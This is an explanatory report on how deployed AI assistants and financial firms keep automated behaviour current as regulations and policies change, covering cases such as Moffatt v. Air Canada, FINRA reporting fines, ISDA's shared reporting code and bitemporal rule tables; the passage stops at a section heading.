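# Keeping deployed AI behavior current as the rules it must follow change

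## How a deployed system falls behind its rules

A company's customer-facing AI assistant has to give answers that agree with statutes, regulators' requirements and the company's own policies on refunds and fees. Those rules change, some of them several times a year, but the assistant does not change with them. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text piece by piece. Until someone changes the assistant's instructions, documents or training, it may well keep giving the answer that was correct last year and sound as confident as before.

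Banks and trading firms had this problem long before language models existed. A regulator announces a new requirement, and from a certain date thousands of automated decisions a day have to come out differently. Compliance departments typically split a rule into obligations, which are specific things that a law, regulation or company policy requires, permits or forbids. They then assign each obligation a control, which is a manual or automated step that ensures the firm meets the obligation or detects when it has not. It is unclear how much of this works for an AI assistant, because much of an assistant's behavior doesn't come from written rules.

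A deployed system that gets a rule wrong can cost a company money even when no regulator is involved. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the adjudicator called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt won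 C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. Nothing in the decision suggests that the bereavement policy had recently changed, so the chatbot misstated the policy, but perhaps not because of a missed update. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports a similar ruling from June 2026, in which the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for false claims in its AI-written search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the sources.

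### The written rule, the encoded rule and the behavior

Distinguishing the written rule, the encoded rule, and the system's behavior helps a company find out where a wrong answer came from. The written rule is the text in a regulation or policy document. The encoded rule is whatever form of it the company has put into its system, such as a line of code, a setting, or a paragraph of instructions. The behavior is the answers the system gives and the actions it takes. A company can look up the written rule and usually the encoded one, but it has to observe the behavior.

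Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, draw a similar distinction for AI agents, which are assistants that can also act through software tools, for instance by cancelling a booking. They call it an execution failure when an agent violates its written instructions, and an alignment failure when it follows them faithfully but they misstate what the organization requires. In their example, an airline's instructions offer $50 to customers who have a delayed flight and ask to change their booking, but the airline meant to compensate anyone with a delay. An agent that takes the instructions literally denies the $50 to a customer who only reports the delay, and making it follow the instructions more strictly will not fix the error.

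Choi and colleagues built test tasks around gaps of this kind. With the policy in its instructions, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 66 percent of the ordinary airline tasks and 1 percent of the new ones. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 62 percent of the ordinary tasks and 30 percent of the new ones. The researchers had found the gaps by looking at tasks that four leading models kept failing, which partly explains the low scores. Still, these were competent agents that lacked a correct policy text.

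### A fee dispute

A hypothetical bank lets customers dispute a fee within 60 days of the charge. On 1 March 2027 the limit rises to 90 days, but only for fees charged on or after that date. 1 March is the effective date, the date from which the new rule applies. The restriction to fees charged on or after that date is an applicability condition, the part of a rule that determines which cases it covers.

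On 10 May 2027, three customers each get in touch about a different fee. The table gives the correct answer for each, along with the answers from two faulty systems, one that nobody updated and one in which somebody simply replaced 60 with 90.

| Fee charged on | Days before 10 May | Correct answer | Old limit still in place | 90 days for every fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | 79 | refuse | refuse | accept (wrong) |
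| 2 March | 69 | accept | refuse (wrong) | accept |
| 15 April | 25 | accept | accept | accept |

The system that nobody updated gets only the February fee right, and the carelessly updated one gets only the March fee right, so a tester who tried just one of the fees could pass a broken system. Testers might call the March fee a flip case, because its correct answer changes with the rule while its facts stay the same. Both limits also apply for a time, since a customer has until 29 April to dispute a fee from 28 February and until 30 May to dispute one from 1 March.

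The 60 days resemble a real American rule on credit-card bills. Under *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, published by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a cardholder's notice has to reach the card issuer within 60 days after the issuer sent the first statement that shows the error. The jump at a single date resembles a British rule change. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had given customers with complaints about car loans extra time to take them to an ombudsman, and then ended the concession. Under the FCA's *Changes to handling rules for motor finance complaints* (2025), a customer whose lender sent its final response on 29 January 2026 has until 29 April 2027 to go to the ombudsman, but a customer whose response went out one day later has only until 30 July 2026. The FCA considered reducing the time gradually but decided that this would confuse people more.

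### Four ways to fall behind

A small rule change in the American bond market, which added one flag to trade reports, led to most of the possible failures, and firms got it wrong for years. When a broker reports a bond trade, the price normally reflects the broker's commission or mark-up. Some trades carry neither, for example because the client pays a yearly fee instead. In *Regulatory Notice 15-47*, FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, told firms to mark such trades with a "No Remuneration" flag, with three exceptions, one of them for trades between dealers. The notice set 23 May 2016 as the start date, though the later settlements count violations from July.

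In the simplest failure, nobody notices a rule change, and the system still runs on the old rule after the effective date, so the bank refuses the March fee. According to Orrick's *Broker-Dealer fined for “No Remuneration” indicators in FINRA reports* (2024), one American broker left the “No Remuneration” flag off about 50,000 reports between 2016 and 2023 and carried out no supervisory reviews that might have caught the error. This is consistent with a missed rule change, though a coding mistake would look the same from outside. In other cases, the system is updated late. British regulators gave Bank of Ireland (UK) until 31 October 2023 to introduce a system that checks the payee's name before a payment goes out. Payment Expert (2026) reports that the bank added the check to one channel in February 2024 and to the other in January 2025, and paid a fine of £3.78 million.

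A firm can also mistranslate a change, updating its system on time but encoding the rule incorrectly. The invented bank's programmer, for example, might count the 90 days from the statement on which the fee appears, as the American card rule does, when the policy counts from the charge. FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $100k fine on UBS Financial Services* describes such a mistake with the municipal-bond version of the flag. The firm's reporting logic wrongly left the flag off every trade in a non-managed account. UBS corrected the logic in July 2021 but didn't begin regular reviews of the flag until December 2023. The broker TP ICAP misread the rule itself. On some trades with several legs, it earned a mark-up on one leg and nothing on another, and it misjudged whether the flag applied to the unpaid leg. As a result, it misreported about 370,000 such trades, according to FX News Group's *FINRA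 fines TP ICAP Global Markets Americas $400,000 for reporting deficiencies*.

A system can also apply a rule to the wrong cases, as when the bank gives 90 days to the February fee. This error is hard to separate from mistranslation, and the UBS error could count as either. But even a correctly encoded rule can be misapplied when the facts change. The trading platform Dealerweb had a customer whose trades fell under the exception for dealers. When the business passed to an affiliate that was not a dealer, the exception stopped applying, but Dealerweb did not update its reporting. FX News Group's *FINRA fines Dealerweb for reporting deficiencies* counts about 180,000 reports without the flag, and Dealerweb learned of the problem from FINRA. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Fined for Submitting Inaccurate Transaction Reports to TRACE* describes the opposite error, in which a firm put the flag on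 trades that did include a commission.

The fourth failure occurs when a company installs a change but the system does not follow it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes an example. In July 2012 the broker Knight Capital was preparing its order router for a new program at the New York Stock Exchange, and a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched the old code on. On 1 August the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the eighth turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. No regulator had amended a rule in this case, but nobody at Knight had noticed that one server was still on the old version.

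In ordinary software, this failure usually happens because someone forgot to update a machine. The problem is considerably broader with language models. An assistant may still answer "60 days" even when its instructions contain the new limit word for word.

### Why finance is the comparison

Financial regulators set dates for their rules, enforce the rules with fines, and keep changing them. In January 2024 the FCA gave lenders extra time to answer one class of car-loan complaints. It extended that time in September, and then made similar rules for a second class. In December 2025 it changed the deadlines again. A compensation scheme followed in 2026, and four challengers took it to court. According to the FCA's *Information for firms on motor finance complaints*, a tribunal suspended parts of the scheme on 2 July, the hearing will run from 16 February to 3 March 2027, and in the meantime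 firms must comply with every rule that is not suspended. A lender's systems therefore have to apply some of the scheme's rules but not others, and the rules that apply may change again in spring 2027.

Failures in finance also leave a public record. The SEC's order on Knight even includes the 97 automated e-mails that mentioned the fault before the market opened and that staff did not act on. By contrast, Air Canada did not tell the tribunal in Moffatt's case what kind of chatbot it had, so readers of the decision cannot tell whether the wrong answer came from an outdated document, a badly written script or a model's fabrication.

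The financial record also has weaknesses. Knight, for example, settled without admitting or denying most of the findings. Regulators publish orders about changes that went wrong and no count of those that went smoothly, so the orders are good evidence of how systems fail but don't reliably show how often.

### Where an assistant's rules can sit

A bank's older software might store the fee limit as one number in one file, but an assistant can store it in any of four places, or in several at once.

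The system prompt is the operator's instructions, which the model receives before the user's message. The bank writes the 60-day limit into it as an ordinary sentence. Software passes this text and the customer's question to the model, which generates its answer one likely word at a time. The instruction makes an answer that follows the policy more likely but, unlike a condition in program code, does not guarantee one. The same policy text can also affect different models differently, as *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) found for agents in public forums. To change the rule, the bank edits the sentence, and new conversations start from the new text.

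With retrieval, the rule stays in a document store. When a question comes in, software searches the store and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. In some designs, including the one from Choi and colleagues, the agent itself runs the search during the conversation. The model then uses the passages much as it uses a prompt, so it takes the bank's fee limit from whichever passage the search returned. If last year's fee schedule is still in the store, the search may return it instead of the new one, or along with it.

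A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set by training and determine how likely each continuation is. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights. A developer supplies example questions with the desired answers, and a training program adjusts the weights until the model tends to produce similar answers. Training a model to follow a policy document without receiving it at question time is called internalization. The bank then has no sentence to edit, so a new limit generally requires more training. Rules also get into the weights unintentionally. A model trained on public web pages was very probably exposed to the American 60-day limit for card disputes, whatever the bank's own policy is.

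A checker is a separate model or program that compares the assistant's answers or actions with a stated policy. For the fee dispute, a few lines of ordinary code could pick the applicable limit and compare it with the time between the charge and the dispute. For policies that are harder to reduce to arithmetic, the checker is often another language model. The one used in *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, receives the policy rules along with each text it classifies. *VEPA* (2026) keeps the policy as formal rules. A language model proposes edits to them, and conventional programs accept only versions that are well formed and free of conflicts. In either case, the checker has its own copy of the rule, which can go out of date separately. If the bank updates the assistant but not the checker, the checker will block the correct answer about the March fee.

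An assistant can stop following a rule even when the rule hasn't changed. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, lists models, indexes, tools and policies among the parts that change repeatedly. When a supplier replaces the model, the bank's old prompt may produce different answers. Similar problems occur with conventional software. Barrentine's *Firm Settles Charges for TRACE Reporting Violations* describes a broker that moved to a new reporting system and left the "No Remuneration" flag off about 183,000 trades.

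## How financial firms turn a regulation into an executable control

A regulator publishes a rule as prose, and some months later a computer has to apply it to a particular trade or fee. In between, someone at the firm has to notice the rule, split it into obligations, find the policies and systems they affect, decide what unclear wording means, write the logic and approve the result. A mistake at any of these steps can look the same from outside, because the customer or regulator sees only a wrong answer.

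### The steps and who signs them

Firms divide this work differently. The table shows a typical arrangement, applied to the hypothetical bank that raises its limit for fee disputes from 60 to 90 days.

| Step | What it produces | In the fee example | Who usually signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the change | Log entry with source and effective date | "Dispute limit changes on 1 March 2027" | Compliance |
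| Split into obligations | List of single requirements with their conditions | 90 days for fees charged from 1 March, 60 days for older ones | Compliance |
| Map | List of affected policies, controls and systems | Fee policy, dispute software, website, assistant | Owner of each policy or system |
| Agree an interpretation | Written answers to unclear points | The day after the charge is day 1 | Legal |
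| Encode | Code or settings, plus test cases | A condition on the charge date | Developers and business analysts |
| Approve | Recorded decision to release | Go-live on 1 March | Compliance and operations |

Rule changes are hard to detect partly because there are so many of them and partly because records are incomplete. *ComplianceNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 regulatory events in 190 countries in 2022. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) points out that official consolidated texts lag behind new notices, and that a register with a missing entry in effect shows a replaced document as current.

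Even a court can miss a rule change. In October 2019 a German administrative court banned evening and Sunday afternoon matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium, relying on noise limits that a revised regulation had raised by five decibels two years earlier. Prior, Hof and colleagues (2025) describe the case in *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes*. They also report that a data-protection act in force since May 2024 was still missing from the government's online text in July 2025.

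The next step is to split the text into separate obligations, because one paragraph of regulation often contains several requirements, with the exceptions elsewhere. The software that Guo and colleagues built stores each obligation in five parts: whom it binds; whether it requires, permits, forbids or only recommends something; the action; the condition; and the provision it comes from. In the fee example, the bank must accept a dispute if the customer raises it within 90 days and the fee dates from 1 March 2027 or later. The 60-day rule for older fees remains a separate obligation, which someone who reads only the amendment could easily leave out.

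Mapping connects each obligation to every place the bank has to change, and any place left off the list will keep using the old figure of 60 days. This can take a long time. At the institution where Guo and colleagues tested their system, the existing compliance platform sorted requirements into 847 categories by regulatory source but needed results sorted by business function. Connecting the new system to the platform took about three months, roughly as long as developing the model.

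Then someone has to decide what the words mean. A programmer computing even a seemingly clear deadline like "within 90 days of the charge" needs to know whether the day of the charge counts and whether the customer's letter must leave or arrive by day 90. If the legal department doesn't decide, the programmer will, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice. TP ICAP misreported multi-leg trades because of a question of this kind.

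The encoded rule can be very short, in this case a single condition on the charge date. The test cases matter as much as the code, and their expected answers should come from the agreed reading. If the programmer runs the code and uses its output as the expected answer, the test will pass even if the code is wrong. For the same reason, someone other than the author should approve the change, and that person should see the legal text, the reading, the code and the test results together.

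### One shared reading of a derivatives rule

Most firms do this work alone, so they can end up reading the same rule differently. In derivatives reporting, some firms now share the work. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) requires the parties to report each contract, and each later change to it, within one business day. The reports go to a trade repository, a company that checks them and passes them to the authorities. The EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), put the number of reported events in 2025 at 13.8 billion in its *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data webinar* (2026).

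The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body with more than 1,000 members, publishes a shared interpretation of such rules called Digital Regulatory Reporting (DRR). ISDA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting (DRR) documentation* describes it as industry-developed and machine-executable. ISDA released the first version in November 2022 for a US rule change, and has since added rules from the EU, Britain, Japan, Australia, Singapore, Canada and Hong Kong.

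DRR runs on the Common Domain Model (CDM), a standard format for describing a trade and what happens to it afterwards. One bank's database might store the trade date as "trade_dt" and another's as "deal_date". Once both banks translate their records into the CDM, the same code can process both sets of records. The developers write that code in Rune, a programming language designed for the purpose.

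ISDA's *DRR Working Group Terms of Reference* (2026) sets out how a working group drafts the shared reading. The group meets every two weeks and is open to firms, service providers and anyone else with a legitimate interest. Members raise questions and propose changes to the code on GitHub. The group makes recommendations by majority but has no final authority. If it can't agree, the chair can postpone the matter or pass it to a steering group. ISDA keeps the minutes, proposed changes and written recommendations, so a later reader can find out why the group chose one reading over another. The terms do not require a regulator to approve anything, so DRR is the industry's view of what a rule means, and a regulator could still disagree with it.

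A firm that adopts DRR still does much of the work itself. In *Industry Perspectives on the ISDA DRR*, ISDA (2025) and the consultancy Capgemini report on interviews with adopters. Four firms, including JP Morgan and BNP Paribas, were using DRR at the time, and another 15 were trying it out. The legal department signs off on the shared interpretation, and the compliance department checks where it differs from the firm's own. Business analysts map the firm's data to the CDM, and operations staff check that the output complies. A first implementation took 12 to 21 months on average, and adding another jurisdiction usually took less than three months.

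All the firms interviewed also had to write their own eligibility logic, the applicability condition that determines which entities, products and jurisdictions a reporting rule covers. Shared code would not have prevented Dealerweb's error, for example, because the firm had not accounted for a change in its customer's status.

### One field, from the rule to a sample trade

Field 2.1 of an EMIR report holds the unique transaction identifier, or UTI, a code that belongs to a single trade. The rule requires both parties to report the same UTI, which lets the repositories match the two reports.

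The logic has to find this code in the trade's data, which may also include a bank's internal deal number and other identifiers. ISDA's *Development Guidelines* include a sample release note, the text that accompanies a new version of the software, describing a correction to this field. The old logic looked for an identifier with an obsolete label from FpML, an older format for derivatives data. The new logic uses the identifier type recorded in the CDM. The correction also removes a step that kept only the last version of the UTI.

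Reviewers then open a sample trade, in this case an option on a contract that pays out if a certain borrower defaults, and check field 2.1 against the expected value. The note refers them to a software tool for that value instead of stating it, so the identifiers here are invented. Suppose the data contains the deal number D1007 and the UTI X52B9, which is the correct output. Logic that looks for the obsolete label may return nothing, and a repository will detect the empty field. If the logic picks the wrong identifier, it returns D1007, which might pass as a UTI but won't match the one in the other party's report.

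The same release note corrects field 1.2, which identifies the firm that submits the report. The correction changed the supervisory authority named in the field's logic to ESMA. The wrong name may have come from the code for the American rules, since the developers had been aligning the EU rules with that code. Reusing code risks errors like this, but reuse is also DRR's main attraction. One firm told ISDA that it had reused 92 percent of its existing DRR code for the Canadian rules.

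The guidelines also say that whenever developers build the CDM, software compares the code excerpts in the manual with the actual code, and any difference causes an error. This prevents the manual from becoming outdated unnoticed, at least where it quotes code.

### Accepted reports and correct reports

The evidence that DRR improves reporting comes mainly from its adopters. One bank told ISDA and Capgemini that repositories had accepted 98.2 percent of its reports under EMIR Refit, the EU's rewrite of its reporting rules, which took effect on 29 April 2024. Another bank reported 100 percent acceptance under Singapore's rules during the launch period. Both figures appear in a publication by the organization that owns DRR. The banks said the rates were higher than in their earlier projects, but the publication doesn't give the earlier rates or compare the banks with similar ones that wrote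 their own code.

ESMA's *Webinar 2024 Report on quality and use of data presentation* (2025) gives rejection rates for the whole EU market of about 20 percent when EMIR Refit started and between 1 and 2.5 percent in February 2025. The DRR bank's 98.2 percent acceptance rate means that 1.8 percent of its reports were rejected, which would have been excellent in the launch week but ordinary ten months later. ISDA says only that the bank achieved this rate "following implementation". Cappitech's *ESMA Annual Report Provides Anticipated Year One EMIR REFIT Stats*, a software vendor's summary, gives a rejection rate of 1.4 percent before EMIR Refit, so firms using their own code had evidently learned to get old-style reports accepted too.

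Acceptance by a trade repository is a weak test of whether a firm has read a rule correctly. A repository can detect a file it can't open, an empty mandatory field, a code of the wrong length or two entries that contradict each other. File problems have become very rare, with S&P Global (2025) citing an ESMA figure of 0.0047 percent of files rejected for their format by the end of February 2025. But the repository does not have the contract, so if a bank reports last month's value for a swap, the number can still pass these checks. The trade repository operator DTCC warns in its *ESMA's 2025 Report on the Quality and Use of Data* that missing, stale or late valuations "may not always prevent submission". The American bond reports had the same weakness, since a report that wrongly lacks the "No Remuneration" flag looks like a report of an ordinary trade with a commission.

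Regulators learn more by comparing the two parties' reports and looking for implausible values. The figures below come from ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) and are approximate shares of the records ESMA examined.

| Problem in EMIR reports | Earlier level | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No matching report from the other party | 30 percent (mid-2024) | 10–12 percent |
| Missing valuation | over 25 percent (peak, spring 2025) | 10 percent |
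| Outdated valuation | 25 percent (mid-2024) | under 5 percent |
| Blank or abnormal end date | 11 percent (mid-2024) | 2 percent |

The problems have become less common, but some remain several times as common as rejections were in early 2025. Slade (2025), in *ESMA's 2024 Data Quality Report*, notes that most of ESMA's indicators stood between 10 and 20 percent in the previous year's edition, against a threshold of 5 percent. Some of these problems have causes other than misreading the rules. For example, a report can go unmatched because the other party reports late or uses a different unique transaction identifier (UTI).

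Follow-up by regulators seems to help. ESMA had national authorities contact 86 firms about 228 reporting problems, and a year later 149 of the problems had shrunk by at least half. Fines are rare. For 2024, ESMA lists two sanctions and measures for breaches of the EMIR reporting duty, with fines totaling €90,000.

Two matching reports can both be wrong if the parties misread the rule in the same way. Shared code makes such an error harder to spot, since two banks that run DRR will tend to agree whether or not the working group understood the rule. A match between a DRR user and a bank with its own code is better evidence that the reports are correct, because the two are less likely to have made the same mistake. If every bank adopted DRR, regulators would lose that comparison.

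### How far independent readers agree

The most direct way to test an interpretation is to have separate teams encode the same legal text and run their versions on the same cases. Firms do something close to this when they compare DRR's output with that of their own reporting logic. According to ISDA, early adopters have used such comparisons to validate or debug their in-house systems, and some firms use DRR only for this purpose. ISDA does not say how many differences they found or how often the shared code was at fault.

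Guo and colleagues measured agreement on an easier task, in which three compliance experts labelled sentences from American securities rules, the EU's investment-services rules and the international Basel III standards for banks. They used kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.89 on whether a sentence requires, permits, forbids or recommends something. It fell to 0.78 on which other provision a sentence refers to, mostly because some references are implicit. It was 0.81 on whether a bank's policy met an obligation fully, partly or not at all.

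These values are high, but the experts followed shared guidelines and only labeled text. A team that writes working logic also has to decide when a period starts, which data field contains the relevant date and what to do if that field is empty. Separate teams would probably agree less often on a complete encoding than these experts did on labels.

### How well language models do the work

ISDA is developing AI agents that would convert rule changes into DRR code and explain the coding choices. Two experiments tested how well language models handle related parts of the process, but both used models that are now well behind the best ones.

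ComplianceNLP, which Guo and colleagues built, extracts obligations from new regulations and compares them with a bank's policies to find gaps. It combines a small language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, with a database of 12,847 provisions and the links between them. The researchers scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a system finds most of the real gaps and raises few false alarms. On 423 pairs of obligations and policies from one institution, it scored 87.7, compared with 84.2 for GPT-4o with document search. Its score fell to 83.4 when it started from raw documents, because errors in extracting obligations carried over into the comparison, and it missed about two obligations per 100 pages.

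The system missed a complete gap in 17 cases. About a third of these involved obligations that the text only implied, and more than a quarter required following several cross-references. The source text supported 97 percent of the system's output for obligations without cross-references, but only 85 percent for those with three or more. The human experts had also agreed least about references.

A financial institution then ran the system alongside its manual process from October 2025 to January 2026. The system processed 9,847 regulatory updates and flagged 1,243 possible gaps, of which analysts confirmed 1,127, or 90.7 percent. The manual process caught 47 gaps that the system missed, so the system's estimated detection rate was 96.0 percent. That estimate excludes any gaps that both missed, and there were probably some, since the system also found 24 gaps that the analysts had not yet flagged.

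Analysts reviewed every result during the trial, though not always thoroughly. At first, 34 percent of them accepted the system's output without checking it, but this fell to 12 percent after the institution introduced weekly exercises. The average time analysts spent on each update fell from 47 minutes to 15, although the total monthly cost rose slightly. The developers also had to retrain the system when a Basel III amendment used an unfamiliar structure of nested conditions.

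Prior and colleagues tested whether a model could apply amendments to the text of a law, a task that looks more mechanical. German amending laws typically contain instructions such as "replace '3,000' with '5,000'", and someone has to apply them to get the current text. The researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, the old wording and the amendment for 908 amended paragraphs from the civil, criminal, commercial and income-tax codes, and compared its output with the official new version. Ignoring spaces, the output was exactly right in 50 percent of cases. The rate ranged from 76 percent for the criminal code to 30 percent for income tax.

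They also tested 117 chains, in which the model applied an average of 2.8 amendments in a row. Only 21 percent came out exactly right, which is roughly what one would expect if errors build up. If each step independently succeeded half the time, about 15 percent of such chains would end correctly. A firm that updates its rule text by repeatedly editing the model's last output would have the same problem unless someone checked the text after each change.

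Many of the inexact results were close. Automatic similarity scores stayed above 90 percent for most of the texts, but those scores barely change when "and" becomes "or", which can reverse the outcome of a case. So a legal expert reviewed 100 of the inexact results. In 36 of them, the error materially changed the content of the section, and in another 12 it was more serious, for example because it affected someone's rights. Once the errors were found, 78 of the 100 results needed at most a local correction. Prior and colleagues conclude that people should treat such output as a draft and verify it.

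Some errors came from extracting the amendments from multi-column PDFs rather than from the model. Extraction mistakes also got into the versions used as the correct answers, especially for income tax. A stronger model would probably do better, but it couldn't restore words missing from an amendment. Older systems show how much the source format matters. Prior and colleagues cite a 2008 program that reached 99.47 percent accuracy on Japanese statutes with only sixteen search patterns, working from structured files. A similar approach reached 37 percent on Greek laws, which came as inconsistent PDFs, and 59 percent after manual corrections. A firm with clean source text may not need a language model for an amendment that only replaces one number with another.

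## Versions, effective dates and the switch to a new rule

Even a perfectly amended text contains only the current wording of a rule, and many cases fall under an older version. On 10 May 2027, the hypothetical bank's latest policy allows 90 days to dispute a fee, but a fee from 20 February is still subject to the earlier 60-day limit. Penalties often work the same way. OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021), which defines a format for legal rules that software can process, gives the example of statutory damages of $500 in 2000, $750 in 2006 and $1,000 in 2010. The date of the offense determines the amount, so someone who broke the law in 2006 owes $750 even if the court decides the case in 2010.

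Other rules depend on a different date. Governatori and Rotolo's *Changing Legal Systems* describes a hypothetical law that sets the top tax rate at 50 percent from 1 January, and an amendment that cuts it to 30 percent on 15 February. An employee who files a return on 20 January pays the higher rate, while one who files after 15 February pays the lower rate, even though both returns cover the previous year's income. The tax rate depends on the filing date, not on when the income was earned, whereas the fee policy goes by the date of the charge. The bank's lawyers have to settle which date counts, because a programmer who reads "from 1 March" might test the date of the dispute instead, which would give the February fee 90 days.

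### A record with two timelines

A rule's effective date and the dates of the events it covers don't depend on when the bank entered the rule in its system. The entry date still matters, because someone may enter a rule late or incorrectly. *The TSQL2 Data Model* (Jensen, Snodgrass and Soo) uses "valid time" for the period when a fact is true in the world and "transaction time" for the period when it is current in the database. A database that stores both is called bitemporal.

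Suppose an employee enters the new fee limit on 20 January 2027 but types 1 April instead of 1 March as the start date, and a colleague corrects the mistake on 20 May. The bank's table then looks like this. The two "charged" columns hold the valid time and the last two hold the transaction time.

| Row | Limit | Charged from | Charged until | Recorded | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 days | 1 Jan 2020 | no end | 1 Jan 2020 | 20 Jan 2027 |
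| 2 | 60 days | 1 Jan 2020 | 31 Mar 2027 | 20 Jan 2027 | 20 May 2027 |
| 3 | 90 days | 1 Apr 2027 | no end | 20 Jan 2027 | 20 May 2027 |
| 4 | 60 days | 1 Jan 2020 | 28 Feb 2027 | 20 May 2027 | – |
| 5 | 90 days | 1 Mar 2027 | no end | 20 May 2027 | – |

Nobody overwrites a limit or a charge date in this table. To make a change, the bank fills in the last column of the outdated rows and adds new rows. A query needs two dates, the date of the charge and a viewing date, which is the day as of which someone wants to see the record. It returns the row that meets both of these conditions:

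- charged from ≤ charge date ≤ charged until
- recorded ≤ viewing date < replaced

On 10 May, a customer disputes the fee from 20 February. Rows 2 and 3 are both current on that day, but the charge date falls in the period row 2 covers, so the limit is 60 days. The fee is 79 days old, so the bank correctly refuses the dispute, even though row 3 holds a newer limit.

On the same day, another customer disputes the fee charged on 2 March. Because of the typing error, this date also falls in row 2, and the bank refuses a dispute it should have accepted.

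On 25 May, after the correction, an employee reviews the second case. A query for 2 March with a viewing date of 25 May returns row 5, which has the 90-day limit, so the customer was in time. The same query with a viewing date of 10 May still returns row 2, so the refusal came from wrong data and the software had worked correctly. If the colleague had typed 1 March over 1 April, the database would show only the 90-day limit, and the bank might waste days looking for a fault in the code.

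The bank can also find the other customers it wrongly refused. The error affected only disputes about March fees that were more than 60 days old. The first of these could arrive on 1 May, and the correction came on 20 May, so staff need to reopen only the refusals from 1 to 19 May of disputes about fees charged from 1 to 19 March. They can't use the table to find customers who read "60 days" somewhere and never wrote in.

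### Repeals and late changes in legal informatics

Researchers in legal informatics, who study how software can represent the law, draw similar distinctions. In LegalRuleML, OASIS separates the time when a rule comes into force, the time when it has its intended effect and the time when it applies. A rule's author can attach these dates to the whole rule or to a single condition within it. The dates are information about the rule, separate from its content, so the bank would store 1 March as one of them and keep the 90 days in the rule itself.

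*Deterministic Legal Agents* (De Martim, 2025) specifies a set of queries that an AI agent can use to look up legal provisions. One query takes two optional dates, which both default to the current time. The first, "at", is the date on which the returned version must be valid. The second, "observerTime", corresponds to the viewing date in the bank's table. An agent that leaves out both dates gets today's version, which is the wrong one for the February fee. Each version also has a separate field for the period in which it applies, because a law can be formally valid before it has any practical effect. The paper presents a design and does not measure how often agents fill in the dates correctly.

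When a rule is removed, what happens to past decisions depends on how it was removed, which two timelines alone do not settle. Governatori and Rotolo distinguish abrogation from annulment. Abrogation usually ends a rule from that point on and leaves its earlier effects in place, while annulment removes the rule and all its effects. If the bank abrogated its 90-day limit in August, customers would keep the refunds they had already received, but if a court annulled the limit, those refunds would lose their basis.

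Some repeals cancel only some of a rule's effects. In one example, a rule from 2006 classes anyone with an annual income under 5,000 euros as needy, and a second rule gives needy people free council housing. In 2007 the legislature retroactively abrogates the first rule, lowers the threshold to 3,000 euros and offers medical aid to needy people. Lawyers may argue that a person with an income of 4,000 euros keeps the housing but doesn't qualify for the medical aid. A program can't work this out from the dates alone, so someone has to specify which effects survive.

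Annulment also requires the program to trace everything that depended on the rule. In the logic that Governatori and Rotolo propose, annulment cancels each conclusion that rested on the annulled rule unless another rule independently supports it. The bank would still owe a refund if, for instance, it had charged the fee twice. Governatori and Rotolo had first tried to model repeals without dates and found the results unsatisfactory. Rotolo (2010), in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic*, later concluded that one of the methods they had rejected can capture significant aspects of repeals under some restrictions.

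### Version numbers and release dates

The software that applies a rule also has version numbers, which show the order of releases but not which cases the rule covers. DRR, the shared code for derivatives reporting, is a well-documented example. FpML's *ISDA DRR Webinar on May 13, 2026* (2026) puts the number of live reporting regimes at nine, with plans for 14.

ISDA's *Versioning* sets out a three-part number, such as 5.2.7. The first part is the major version, and a new major version may break software that firms built on the previous one. The second part changes when developers add a feature, such as support for a new type of event, that doesn't break existing software. The third part, the patch number, changes when they fix an error, for example in the logic of a condition. Firms need to test patches too. A patch should not break their software, but correcting a condition may change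 which trades meet it and therefore what firms report.

Developers build the next major version separately, under a label such as 6.0.0-DEV.12. They can make incompatible changes to it while the production version receives mostly bug fixes. Firms that have not upgraded can stay on an older production version for a time. In ISDA's example, version 5 is current, versions 4 and 3 may still have support, version 2 has reduced long-term support and version 1 has none. But continued support doesn't mean that an old version contains the rules now in force, so firms have to check this separately.

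Under ISDA's *Major release scheduling guidelines*, a steering group should review each major release at least three months before the planned date, and ideally plan 9 to 12 months ahead. Changes that break existing software have to wait for a major release, and the group tries to provide a migration guide with them. It can override the guidelines by a formal vote in exceptional circumstances. If part of a release isn't ready, the group either postpones the release or drops that part. The regulator's effective date stays the same in either case, so a firm that was counting on the release may need its own temporary solution.

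Firms cannot plan this way for sanctions lists, which name people, companies and ships they must not do business with. A new entry can bind as soon as the authority publishes it, because advance notice would give the target time to move its money. Banks can prepare by having their screening software load the list as data, so that a new name requires no new code, and by approving the loading procedure beforehand. For sanctions, the bitemporal table needs times of day as well as dates. If an authority publishes a name at 13:00, a payment to that person goes out at 14:00 and the bank loads the name at 16:00, the payment breached the sanctions. The bank needs both the publication time and the loading time to establish that the cause was a late update and not a screening fault.

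### Switching a live system

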